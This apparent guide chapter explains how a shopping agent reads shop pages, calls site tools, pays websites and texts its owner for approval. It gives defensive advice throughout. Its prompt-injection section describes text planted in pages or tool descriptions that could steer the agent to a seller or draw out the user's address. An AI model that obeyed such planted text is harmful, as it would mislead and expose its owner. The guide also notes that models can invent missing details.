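Fetching text works best when the agent only needs to read. If a page shows whether an item is in stock only after someone picks a size, the agent may need a full browser. The agent looks at the page's structure or a screenshot, clicks a button, and looks again, and the developer pays for the model to read each new view. Firecrawl's version, Interact, keeps the browser open between steps, so a size chosen in one step stays chosen in the next (Tuychiev, 2026, *Mastering Firecrawl's interact endpoint*). Cloudflare sells a similar service that lets a person take over when the agent gets stuck, for example at a login page.

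The third choice is for the shop to offer tools that the agent can call directly. The main standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A shop that supports it runs a server that lists the available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The agent reads the list, calls a tool such as "search_products" with a size and a maximum price, and gets back structured data. The agent doesn't need a browser, but someone has to connect it to the shop's server first.

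WebMCP moves the tools into the web page. The page registers them with the browser, and an agent that controls the browser can call them while the agent's owner is logged in and watching. *How to Use WebMCP with a Headless Agent (Claude Code) Using Firecrawl* (Bray, 2026) demonstrates this with a restaurant's booking form. The agent sends the name, phone number, date, time and party size in one call, and the site's code fills in the form and returns any errors. Without WebMCP, the agent has to find each box, fill it in and take a screenshot to check its work.

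The best evidence on these choices comes from Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*. They built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a checkout. Each agent used one of four methods, and the researchers averaged the results over four models:

| Method | Tasks exactly right | F1 | Tokens per task | Model cost per task | Time per task |
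|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | 52 cents | 291 seconds |
| Cleaned text from a search index | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | 10 cents | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | 27 cents | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | 10 cents | 53 seconds |

F1 gives partial credit. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the agent's answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that it found. With plain MCP, each shop in the test had its own tools and data format. NLWeb builds on MCP, but every shop accepts questions in ordinary language and returns data in the same vocabulary.

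The browser did worst overall, but it did well on the tasks most like the shoe errand. When agents using GPT-5 looked for the cheapest offer, they got 75% of the tasks exactly right with the browser, 72% with cleaned text, 69% with MCP and 65% with NLWeb. There were only 26 such tasks, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The browser cost 37 cents per task and took nearly eight minutes, while cleaned text cost 14 cents and took about two. So with a capable model, the advantages of text are mostly cost and speed.

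The test favored cleaned text because the search index covered exactly the four relevant shops and none of them blocked the crawler. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may handle a browser better.

Steiner and colleagues did not test WebMCP, which is only starting to reach real shops. In August 2026 Shopify added ten WebMCP tools to every shop that uses its standard Liquid design system, and OpenAI added support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that Cloudflare customers can switch on a preview, but they still need their own MCP server to offer product search through WebMCP.

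WebMCP is still a draft. Chrome began a public trial in June and planned to include it fully in version 157, around November. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Firefox and Safari had not committed to it by late August. An agent also has to open a page to find out whether the page has tools, as Chrome for Developers (2026) acknowledges. The tools also depend on accurate information, and InfoQ (2026) reports that early adopters still had to supply accurate policies, product rules and exceptions.

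For the shoes, the agent should use a shop's own tools where they exist and fetch the page's text where they don't. It should use a browser only for pages that need clicks. Steiner and colleagues also recommend browsing only as a fallback. The agent can also get a few large retailers' prices directly from Firecrawl's Alexandria library.

### Missing content, wrong fields and old copies

Firecrawl can return clean text that is missing an important line. It may have captured the page before a script finished, or its filter may have removed a delivery notice along with the footer. A developer can check the filter by fetching about 20 product pages with it on and off and looking for the delivery charge in both versions. If the charge is missing only when the filter is on, the developer can turn it off or name the part of the page to keep, which uses more tokens.

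A blocked request can also look like a success. If the shop's site returns an error page, Firecrawl passes on its text and charges one credit. The agent's program should check the status code that comes with each page, or the model may infer that the shop doesn't stock the shoe.

Wrong values are harder to spot because they look like right ones. A shoe page may show a normal price, a sale price and a members' price, and a field called just "price" could hold any of them. Firecrawl advises developers to say where on the page to look and to tell the model to return nothing rather than guess if the information is missing. It also warns that demanding a minimum number of items can make the model invent some. Site tools carry a similar risk. In Bray's restaurant example, if the owner leaves out a required detail such as the phone number, the agent asks for it or makes one up.

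An agent can choose the wrong product even when its data is accurate. Steiner and colleagues studied the errors of two of their models and found that agents using MCP and NLWeb picked wrong products more often than they missed right ones. In searches for a specific product, the agent using GPT-4.1 and MCP picked the wrong product 20 times and the wrong variant 14 times. When an agent shops for shoes, its program should use ordinary code to check the size, model and price against the owner's request before it proposes a pair.

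Old copies are the easiest of these problems to fix. By default, Firecrawl returns a stored copy if it is less than two days old, and it lists product pages as a good use for stored copies. A stored copy is fine for a first comparison but risky for the price the owner approves. As with Exa, setting the maximum age to zero forces a new fetch. Firecrawl warns that fresh fetches take longer and fail more often, so the agent should use them only for the pair it is about to propose. A stored copy costs the same one credit, so using one at that point saves no credits.

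### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone puts text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the shop's page as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In one harmless case, a man hid instructions in his LinkedIn profile that changed how recruiters' automated messages addressed him. When an agent is shopping, planted text could push it towards a particular seller or try to make it reveal the user's address.

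Cleaning a page does not solve this. Firecrawl points out that conversion to Markdown can make hidden text visible but leaves it in the data. Named fields help somewhat, because a price field that accepts only a number cannot contain instructions. But the model that fills in the fields reads the whole page, so planted text could still make it return a false price.

Firecrawl offers an optional check in which a separate model looks for injections before any other Firecrawl model reads the page. If it finds one, Firecrawl returns an error and no content. The check adds 4 credits per page, bringing the total for ten pages to about 4 cents on the Standard plan. If the check itself fails, or the page is too long for it, Firecrawl returns the page with a warning, so the agent's program should discard any page with a warning. Firecrawl's description gives no detection rate, so customers who depend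 on the check should test it with harmless planted text.

Other defences are designed for attacks that get through. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that compares each action with the user's goal before the agent carries it out. For example, an agent asked to find shoes has no reason to open its owner's email. The check also uses a language model, so it can make mistakes.

Site tools need the same caution as pages, because a dishonest site can put instructions in a tool's description or results. ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a site, and asks again before making purchases or sharing personal information, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. OpenAI also reviews each use of a tool for safety, but warns that this doesn't make the site trustworthy.

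The most dependable protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. The part that reads shop pages doesn't need access to the owner's card, email or saved addresses. It can pass a shop, a product and a price to a separate program, which rejects anything over $120 and requires the owner's approval before paying. This would stop an injection from spending the money unnoticed, but an injection could still steer the agent to a worse pair of shoes at $115, and the owner might well approve the purchase because it looks reasonable.

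## Getting permission from websites and paying them

Many websites make their money from adverts and subscriptions. An agent doesn't look at adverts and has no reason to subscribe to a site it needs once, but the site still pays to serve it the page. On the shoe errand, this is mainly a problem for the sites that test and review running shoes, because a shop can cover the cost of the visit if it sells a pair.

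### The publishers' case and the owner's

For about 30 years, websites let search engines copy their pages and got readers in return. AI companies also copy the pages but send back far fewer readers. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) reports that they make between a hundred and tens of thousands of requests for each visitor they send. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website.

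AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements with publishers since 2023, but Weiss and colleagues think licensing is unlikely to replace all the lost income from referrals, adverts and affiliate links, which pay a site commission when its readers buy something. If people can no longer make money testing shoes, they will stop, and agents will have only the sellers' claims to rely on.

The agent's owner has a good case too. The owner could open the same page for free, ignore the adverts and write down the price, so it is hard to see why sending a program should make the visit illegitimate. In *宣佈推出 Monetization Gateway*, on the Chinese edition of its blog, Cloudflare makes the commercial argument that each agent acts for a paying person, so a site that blocks agents blocks its own customers. The shoe agent also differs from most crawling because it needs a page only once. In June 2026,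 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training, which uses the content permanently.

The owner's argument is stronger for shops, while the publishers' is stronger for review sites, whose income depends entirely on readers' attention. The figures should be treated with some caution because they all come from Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking and charging bots. The 40% figure is also a worst case and doesn't show that AI caused the fall.

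### How a site states its terms

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file that a site publishes at a standard address. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. Cloudflare has extended the format with "content signals", which cover what happens to a page after a program has fetched it. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, give this example:

```
User-agent: *
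Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

The asterisk means that the rules apply to every crawler, and the last line opens the whole site to them. The middle line allows search indexing and refuses AI training. It also sets one of three levels of use:

- "Immediate" lets a program interact with the page but not store or reuse anything.
- "Reference" lets it index the page, quote excerpts and link back.
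- "Full" lets it summarise and reproduce the content.

The shoe agent needs only the first level if it checks a price and does not store the page. A search service that gives agents the full text of stored pages seems to need the third level.

Robots.txt rules are only requests. IT-Administrator's *Sichtbar bleiben, KI-Training verweigern* notes that the file can neither identify who is crawling nor stop a crawler that ignores it. It is also debatable whether a file written for crawlers applies to an agent that opens one page because someone asked it to. An agent that follows the file anyway will lose access to a few pages but avoid most disputes.

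### How a site enforces them

A site can only turn a program away if something inspects each request before the site answers it. Cloudflare does this for more than 20% of web domains, whose traffic passes through its network. It classifies bots by what they do. Search includes crawlers that fill a search index, and Agent includes programs that fetch a page live for a waiting person. Data Collection includes price scraping, and Transact includes checkout. A site can therefore admit the crawler that feeds a search service and still refuse an agent that later checks a price.

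Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. To get a bot verified, its operator must identify it honestly and not abuse the access. Verification no longer guarantees entry, since the site must also allow that category of bot. Lee and Becker add that a bot which reproduces content in full cannot be verified at all.

Honest identification is difficult because any program can claim any name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, addresses this with digital signatures:

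1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the site's domain and an expiry time.
3. The software sends the signature with the request and states where to find the public key.
4. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

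A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. A thief who copies the signature cannot use it on another site, and it soon expires. But the signature doesn't prove that the agent's owner asked for the visit, or that the operator will respect the site's terms.

Tokens from Skyfire, a payments startup, identify the person behind the agent as well as the platform that runs it, according to Akamai's *No Free Crawls* (2025). That gives a site more reason to trust the visit, but that person can no longer browse without giving a name, as an ordinary shopper can.

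When an agent reads a site through a service such as Firecrawl, the site sees the service's request and not the agent's. Lee and Becker propose that each request carry a line naming the company behind it, and that intermediaries pass this line along. Until sites and services adopt something like this, an agent's access depends partly on how the service's other customers behave.

### What changed on September 15

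Cloudflare had planned to treat each crawler according to all of its purposes starting September 15, 2026. The main problem was mixed-use crawlers, which gather pages for both search and AI training and make up 36.6% of verified crawler traffic on Cloudflare's network. Under the July plan, a site that blocked training would also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers, and so risked disappearing from search results.

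The final rules were milder. After talks with the companies, Cloudflare created the label "Accountable" for operators that meet four conditions or commit to a date for doing so. The conditions are to let sites opt out of AI training, let them opt out of AI summaries, show how the operator uses individual pages, and confirm that opting out of training won't affect search rankings. Cloudflare gave the label to Apple, Google and Microsoft. Sites can now choose a setting called Disallow AI Training, which allows Accountable crawlers for search but blocks other mixed-use crawlers.

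So the deadline didn't force anyone to split a crawler in two, and part of the result isn't in place yet. Microsoft aims to support the new opt-out through robots.txt in early 2027, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*.

A less noticed change matters more for the shoe errand. Cloudflare now recommends that new sites with adverts block agents on the pages where the adverts appear, and that all other sites let agents in. It also moved existing sites that had used its old "Block AI Bots" switch to the stricter agent setting. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* describes that switch as a block on training crawlers and unverified bots that behave like them. Some owners who only wanted to stop training may now be turning away shopping agents without meaning to.

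Under Cloudflare's recommended settings, an agent can usually access a shop without adverts but often can't access a review site that has them. Cloudflare detects adverts automatically, so a shop that runs them for other brands could end up in the stricter group.

### Contracts and paid libraries

Some services pay for access in bulk, so their customers don't have to deal with each website. The clearest example is Firecrawl's deal with Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid data service for Wikipedia and its sister projects. Firecrawl was handling 2 to 3 million requests a month for Wikipedia data. It answered them by running browsers on its servers and scraping the same pages repeatedly, which Wikimedia Enterprise says wasted resources on both sides.

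In March 2026 Firecrawl began sending these requests to Wikimedia's paid API. Firecrawl co-founder Ciarla (2026) says in *Partnering with Wikipedia for a More Sustainable Web* that customers get faster and more consistent results without changing their code. Ciarla calls this the company's first such data partnership.

Neither Firecrawl nor Wikimedia gave the price in its announcement, but Firecrawl's rates suggest that it is small. Firecrawl charges 0.083 cents per basic page on its Standard plan, so 3 million pages a month would bring in about $2,500. At the smallest plan's rate of 0.32 cents, they would bring in less than $10,000. Firecrawl would lose money on these requests if it paid Wikimedia more than that.

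The deal is also a weak precedent for other publishers. Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone reuse its text, so Firecrawl is paying for a better supply of that text, not for permission to use it. A magazine that tests shoes, for example, would be selling both the supply of its text and permission to use it.

Firecrawl's Alexandria library extends the idea to more sources. It combines several kinds of material behind one API:

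- data from official providers, which Firecrawl pays under individual agreements
- Firecrawl's own indexes of scientific abstracts, software documentation and laws
- connectors that extract information from particular websites
- the open web, through Firecrawl's ordinary search and scraping

Only the first of these clearly involves paying the source. Firecrawl lists the connectors separately from the paid agreements, so a retailer whose prices are available through Alexandria may not have agreed to this or earn anything from it. A buyer who cares about permission would need to ask about each source. In March Firecrawl was also planning a programme to pay individual creators, but it gave no rates.

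### Tolls for each page or use

A small site is unlikely to negotiate a contract with every AI company, so several firms offer to collect payments on its behalf. Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A crawler can request a page, receive a refusal that includes the price, and try again with an offer to pay exactly that amount. It can also state a maximum in its first request. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), if the maximum is 2 cents and the page costs 1 cent, the crawler pays 1 cent. Cloudflare applies the site's security rules first, so a bot that the site has blocked can't pay for access.

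TollBit sells a similar "tollbooth". In September 2025, more than 3,000 sites used it to monitor over 1.5 billion scrapes a quarter, and it redirected roughly 450 million bot visits a quarter to its paywall. Akamai doesn't say how many of those bots paid.

Pay Per Use, which Cloudflare moved into beta on September 30, charges AI companies when they use content, rather than when they crawl it. The AI company names a use, such as quoting a page in an answer, and sets a price, which publishers can accept or decline. This suits search companies better than paying for each crawl, because they crawl many pages that no customer ever sees. But it relies on the AI company to report its own use honestly.

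| Way to pay | Who sets the price | What triggers payment | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecrawl's deal with Wikimedia | The two parties | Access to Wikimedia's paid API | None |
| Alexandria's official providers | Firecrawl and each provider | Depends on the agreement | None |
| Pay Per Crawl | The site | Each page fetched | Varies by site |
| TollBit | The site | Access by a bot | Varies by site |
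| Pay Per Use | The AI company | Reported use of the content | Varies by programme |
| Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway | The seller | Each request | $0.001 to $100 |

These announcements give counts of sites, scrapes and redirects, but none includes what any site has earned. A publisher charging 1 cent a page would need 100,000 paid requests to earn $1,000.

### One x402 payment, from refusal to receipt

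The Monetization Gateway uses x402, an open protocol for paying inside an ordinary web request. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-neglected status code for "Payment Required". Suppose a shoe review costs 1 cent, the price in one of Cloudflare's examples. The payment would go like this:

1. The agent's program requests the review.
2. The server refuses with code 402. A header in its reply, described in Cloudflare's *x402*, contains the price, the accepted currency and the payment details.
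3. The program checks the price against the owner's limits. If it is low enough, the program signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent from the agent's digital wallet to the seller.
4. The program repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. A payment service called a facilitator checks the authorisation and transfers the money. Cloudflare uses Coinbase's facilitator, which moves USDC, Circle's digital dollar, over a blockchain called Base.
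6. The server sends the review and a receipt that identifies the transaction. The program should store the receipt.

The agent needs no account with the seller, no password and no subscription. Card payments are a poor fit because the fee on a 1-cent charge would exceed the charge. Lohe and colleagues aim to settle each payment in under a second. Having to sign up may also put buyers off. API2PDF, which sells document conversion through the Gateway, lost more than half of its sales conversions when it asked customers for a credit card after the first month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*.

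The same design has drawbacks for the buyer. Payments can't be reversed through a chargeback, so the buyer can't reclaim the cent if the review turns out to be three sentences long. Prices can reach $100, and a badly written program could approve a payment that large. Some sellers also use variable pricing, where the agent authorises a maximum and the seller later reports the amount due. As with the budget for the shoes, ordinary code should enforce the limits. Keeping only a few dollars in the agent's wallet caps the loss if that code fails.

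At 1 cent each, ten pages would add 10 cents to the errand. That is more than twice the 4.5 cents for searching with Exa Auto, but less than the 31 cents for reading ten long pages with the model in the earlier example. At the Gateway's minimum of a tenth of a cent, the ten pages would cost 1 cent. The fees would matter more for research. At 1 cent a page, a query that uses 62 pages, the average Circle found for Parallel's Ultra setting, would cost 62 cents in fees.

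Few agents will face such a charge yet, because the Gateway is in closed beta and both buyers and sellers must be in the United States. The four live uses Cloudflare lists are AI models, web search, stock-market signals and PDF conversion; none is a shop or a product review site. Amazon's cloud business has offered publishers a similar way to charge agents since June, The Defiant reports.

### What the courts have decided about scraping

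Two American lawsuits test whether a company may scrape search results after the search engine has tried to stop it. Both rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. Both are at an early stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

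Google sued SerpApi, which resells its search results, in December 2025. It accused SerpApi of bypassing SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping out scrapers. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims. As Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* explains, she divided the results into two groups:

- Some results contain no copyrighted content, so the DMCA doesn't protect them. The judge dismissed these claims for good.
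- Other results include licensed material, such as images. Google hadn't shown that the copyright owners authorised it to guard their work with SearchGuard, but it could amend these claims.

Google amended its complaint and dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps results, according to *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* (Weld, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the amended complaint too, in November, because Google hadn't alleged enough for her to infer that the content was creative enough for copyright. Google had until November 30 to amend it again, or the case would end.

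SerpApi has been winning in court against Google, but Search Engine Roundtable stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that scraping is lawful. The DMCA sets damages for each violation, and SerpApi (2026) calculated that even the minimum would come to $7.06 trillion.

Reddit's case has gone the other way. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google, which shows them in search results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, got past SearchGuard to collect these posts, and that the AI search company Perplexity used their services to avoid Reddit's own restrictions. SerpApi replied that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in most of the posts and that SearchGuard belongs to Google (Weld, 2026, *Web Scraper Seeks Toss Of Reddit Copyright Claims*).

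On July 31 a federal judge in New York let most of the case proceed. He dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims but kept a civil conspiracy claim, according to Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire*. He said the result differed from Google's because Google had made only general statements about its licences, while Reddit pointed to a contract with Google that expressly forbids certain uses.

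The newest ruling, reported on December 3, keeps Oxylabs in the case as well. Koenig (2026) writes in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that the judge was not persuaded by the arguments that Oxylabs also has legitimate uses and is a Lithuanian company.

In *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) objects to both lawsuits. He argues that tollbooths meant for AI companies lock out everyone else, and that Google built its own business by scraping. He has a point about ordinary users, but a buyer has to plan for how courts may apply the law.

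For that buyer, the most important fact is that Perplexity is a defendant. Paying someone else to scrape doesn't keep a customer out of court. Someone who runs one shopping agent is an unlikely target, but a company that sells such agents should ask its suppliers:

- whether they collect results themselves or scrape another search engine
- whether they try again from a different address after a site blocks them
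- whether they will cover a customer's legal costs if a site sues

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026), the California judge accepted that rotating internet addresses, imitating a browser and solving human-verification puzzles to get past Google's SearchGuard count as circumvention. Google lost for other reasons. A magazine that blocks agents from its own shoe reviews would probably have a stronger case, because it usually owns the text and chose the barrier itself. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as a shoe's price, so an agent that reads prices from open shop pages runs much less risk under the law against circumvention. A shop may still object on other grounds, such as its terms of use.

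### Rules for the errand

A developer can turn all this into a short set of rules for the agent's program:

1. **Start with pages that admit agents.** Check robots.txt before opening a page, and skip any page it closes to agents.
2. **Identify the agent honestly.** Send its real name, and sign requests if the operator supports Web Bot Auth.
3. **Use excerpts from closed review sites.** If a site admits search crawlers but not agents, the excerpt and link from the search service may be enough.
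4. **Set two spending limits.** One cent a page and 10 cents an errand are reasonable for shoes. Pay only when the page could change the choice, and never pay to see a shop's price when other shops show theirs for free.
5. **Treat a refusal as an answer.** The status code in the site's reply tells the program what to do next.

| Reply | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 402 (payment required) | Pays if the price is within both limits, and otherwise skips the page |
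| 403 (forbidden), or a test for human visitors | Stops, and does not try again from another address or in disguise |
| 429 (too many requests) | Waits as long as the site asks, then tries once more |
| A login page | Leaves the page for the owner to open |

The program should also keep a list of the pages it skipped. If two shops refused the agent, its owner should know before approving a $115 pair of shoes, because one of those shops may sell the same pair for less.

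## Texting and calling people

The agent has found a pair of shoes and needs its owner's permission to buy them. It could ask through its own app, but only if the owner had installed it, created an account and allowed notifications. A text message arrives in an app already on the phone, and the owner can reply hours later with one word.

Linq claims that people open about 98% of messages sent over Apple's iMessage, but only about 20% of emails. These are a seller's figures, and an owner who opens a message may not read it carefully.

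Text is a poor way to browse. An app can show ten pairs of shoes side by side and sort them by price, while a text thread shows one thing after another. The average American can choose from about 800,000 menu items and grocery products on DoorDash, according to the company's *Stop Scrolling, Just Ask* (2026). Texting works when the agent has already narrowed such a list to one or two options.

### One message, out and back

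To use Linq, a developer needs an access token (a kind of password for programs) and at least one phone number. Linq also recommends setting up a web address where it can send reports of events, called webhooks, so the agent's program doesn't have to check every few seconds whether the owner has replied.

The approval message then travels like this:

1. The agent's program sends Linq a request with its own number, the owner's number and the text. If the two have never exchanged messages, the same request opens the conversation, as Linq's *Sending Messages* explains.
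2. Linq sends the message over iMessage, SMS (the original text-message system) or RCS, the newer standard meant to replace SMS. It gives the program an ID for the conversation and the name of the service it used.
3. Linq reports when the message reaches the phone and when the owner reads it, if the service provides that information.
4. The owner types "yes", and Linq forwards the reply to the program's web address.
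5. The program checks a signature on the report, using a secret it shares with Linq. This stops a stranger who finds the address from faking a yes.
6. The program adds the reply to the text that the model reads, and uses the conversation's ID to answer in the same thread.

Chat SDK, a programming library for chatbots, handles much of this for the developer. It treats a thumbs-up and a typed reply as separate events, which matters because many people use a thumbs-up to mean "I've seen this" rather than "buy it".

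If a lost connection keeps Linq's reply from reaching the program, the program may send the proposal again, and an owner who answers both copies could end up with two pairs of shoes. Developers usually prevent this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the service can detect a repeat and send the message only once. Linq makes this key optional for iMessage, but purchase proposals should include it.

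Delivery speed is rarely a problem. Linq advertises a delay of under 120 milliseconds for its iMessage API, while a model often needs several seconds to write its reply. The agent can show the three typing dots while its owner waits. Linq also promises 99.95% availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime a month.

### From business cards to agents

Linq began in 2019 with digital business cards, which people shared through QR codes or by tapping phones, according to Bham Now's *Birmingham startup raises $20M in funding for AI-powered messaging* (2026). The cards grew into a tool for sales teams. Their companies wanted a better way than SMS to reach customers, but disliked Apple's official business channel, whose grey bubbles and branding make it obvious that a company is writing. In February 2025 Linq gave them an API for ordinary iMessage conversations, and its annual recurring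 revenue doubled in eight months, according to *Linq Raises $20M* (2026).

Linq's move to agents began when The Interaction Company of California asked to use its API for Poke, an assistant it was building that people text to manage their calendars and other tasks. After Poke went viral in September 2025, other AI companies asked Linq for the same thing. Linq chose to become their supplier instead of staying a small part of the sales-software business.

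By February 2026 Linq had more than 100 customers, whose agents had 134,000 monthly users and exchanged 30 million messages a month. That is about 224 messages per user, or seven a day. Linq also reported net revenue retention of 295%, which means existing customers were paying nearly three times what they had before, usually a year earlier. With so few customers, one successful customer like Poke could account for much of that increase.

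In November Linq announced that it had handled more than 1 billion messages in total, which implies fast growth. Even if the API had carried 30 million messages a month for its whole first year, the total in February would have been 360 million. Linq would then have needed to average about 67 million a month, more than double the February rate, to reach 1 billion by mid-November. Growth may have been slower than this, because the later total may include incoming messages that the earlier figure left out.

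Linq now sells two services besides messaging. The first, HD Calling, lets an agent hold voice calls. Voice systems typically use one program to turn the other person's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read it aloud, though some newer models work directly with sound. An agent could call a small shop to ask whether it has the shoes in size 10.

The computer-use service gives an agent a physical computer on which it can operate software as a person would. This helps with programs that have no API, but the test with simulated shops showed that it is slow and expensive for shopping. Linq has published much less about how customers use these two services than about its messaging.

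### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Who can receive it | Main features | How the developer pays | What identifies the sender | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | Almost every mobile phone | Text and links | Per message, plus carrier fees | A phone number | Phone carriers |
| RCS | Most recent smartphones | Images, read receipts, typing dots | Usually per message | A number or a verified business profile | Carriers and Google |
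| iMessage through Linq | Apple devices | Groups of up to 31, reactions, read receipts | Flat fee per number | A phone number | Apple |
| Apple Messages for Business | Apple devices | One-to-one chats, no read receipts | Depends on the provider | A registered business | Apple |
| WhatsApp | WhatsApp users | Images, buttons, read receipts | Mostly per message | A business profile | Meta |
| Phone call | Every phone | Live conversation | Usually per minute | A number, sometimes a name | Carriers |

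SMS reaches the most people, but American carriers require businesses that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register first. Linq says registration takes weeks and presents iMessage as a way to skip it, because the messages travel through Apple's servers. Developers still need another channel to reach Android users. Linq's interface also covers RCS and SMS, so one program can use all three.

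Sending an SMS in the US costs about 1 cent, including carrier fees. The errand needs at least four messages: the owner's request, the proposal, the owner's approval and a confirmation. The proposal is long enough for carriers to bill it as two messages, so the total is about 5 cents, slightly more than the searches cost with Exa Auto. At that rate, the messages for a user who exchanges 224 a month would cost at least $2.24.

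Linq claims to charge about 90% less than older messaging companies, according to Pulse 2.0's *Linq*. Its flat fee makes extra messages free until the developer needs another number, so the saving depends on how many messages each number handles. A developer with 20 users who each text twice a week could easily pay more than they would for SMS.

Linq compares itself with nine other providers, including Twilio, Vonage and Sinch, in a blog post summarised by Plushcap (2026). It presents itself as the only one of the ten with native iMessage. Most of the others built their businesses on SMS and phone calls. The comparison leaves out Photon and Sent, younger companies that compete for the same developers, so it doesn't show that Linq is the only choice.

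Several well-established suppliers offer developers access to Apple's official business channel, including Twilio and Cisco's Webex. Twilio's version has a verified logo and a way to hand the conversation to an employee, and Twilio also advertises end-to-end encryption. With any supplier, the agent's program has to read the messages to act on them, so card numbers and passwords don't belong in the thread.

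### How DoorDash takes orders by text

DoorDash has been testing text ordering since September 30, 2026. The beta is open to iPhone users in the United States who join a waiting list. DoorDash plans to add Android later, according to Infobae's *Pedir comida sin usar apps y por mensaje de texto* (2026), but has not given a date.

The service recognises customers by their phone number, which DoorDash links to their account, including past orders, food preferences and a saved payment method. A customer can text "order my usual", and the agent selects the right restaurant and dish, along with any usual changes, such as leaving out the coriander. For a new request, it searches nearby restaurants, checks their menus, builds a cart and can send photos of the food. The customer confirms in the thread without opening the app, and the agent places the order, according to Digital Trends.

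This is easier than the shoe errand because DoorDash runs both the agent and the checkout. It already has the customer's address and card, and it doesn't have to persuade another company to let a program use its website.

Some early testers found that prices or images in DoorDash's messages differed from those in its app. DoorDash promised a corrected version to the next people it admits from the waiting list, and advises customers to check their cart before paying. Infobae doesn't report how often the errors occurred or what caused them. These mismatches matter more in a text thread than in an app, because the customer may look only at the message before approving the order.

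The agent can also join a group text and collect everyone's lunch order, according to Entrepreneur's *DoorDash Wants You to Ditch Its App*. Apple's business channel allows only one-to-one chats, so this feature probably depends on ordinary iMessage. Group orders also make approval harder to judge. If one colleague texts "yes, get it" but the order will be charged to another's card, the agent should wait for the cardholder to approve.

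DoorDash's text ordering builds on Ask DoorDash, the assistant in its app. The company reports that customers fill grocery baskets five times faster with the assistant, and that these baskets are worth nearly 50% more and contain about 60% more distinct items. The baskets may be larger simply because people planning a large weekly shop are more likely to use the assistant. A fuller basket is also better for DoorDash but not necessarily for the customer, who may have meant to buy less.

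None of these figures covers ordering by text, which could easily have the opposite effect. A customer who texts "my usual" can buy one lunch quickly and sees fewer tempting extras.

### What Apple and Meta allow

An agent can message iPhone users through two Apple services. On ordinary iMessage, it has a phone number and can write first, as a person can. On Apple Messages for Business, it belongs to a registered company and normally has to wait for the customer to write first. Linq's *Apple Messages* lists invitations as the only exception.

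The ordinary route has better features but weaker protection. In December 2023, Apple blocked Beeper Mini, an unapproved app that brought iMessage to Android phones. Linq also warns that a new number is more likely to be flagged if it is used to start a conversation with a message containing a link. The agent in the shoe errand avoids this problem if its owner texted first, but an agent that contacts a stranger should send any link in a later message.

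Apple's business channel has clear rules, but they suit an airline's customer service better than a personal agent. The 2024 version of Apple's guidance requires bots to connect through an approved Messaging Service Provider and to let customers reach a person. Businesses must also have staff available during business hours. Apple's *Responding to Customers* adds that a bot must pass any request it doesn't understand to a staff member. These requirements are feasible for a large company but not for a lone developer with a shopping agent.

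Apple has nevertheless started to admit AI agents. In June 2026 it approved Poke, the first outside AI agent in the Messages app, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent*. By November Linq was a Messaging Service Provider, so it can now offer customers the official channel too, and fall back on it if Apple restricts ordinary iMessage lines. But an agent that moved there would lose its group chats and read receipts, and Apple would still control both channels.

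Meta has already restricted agents on WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to ban companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot, starting January 15, 2026. Shops could still use AI to serve their own customers. A DoorDash bot that takes food orders would be allowed, but a personal agent that buys shoes from any shop probably would not. DoorDash is talking to Meta and other AI companies about bringing its ordering service to their apps.

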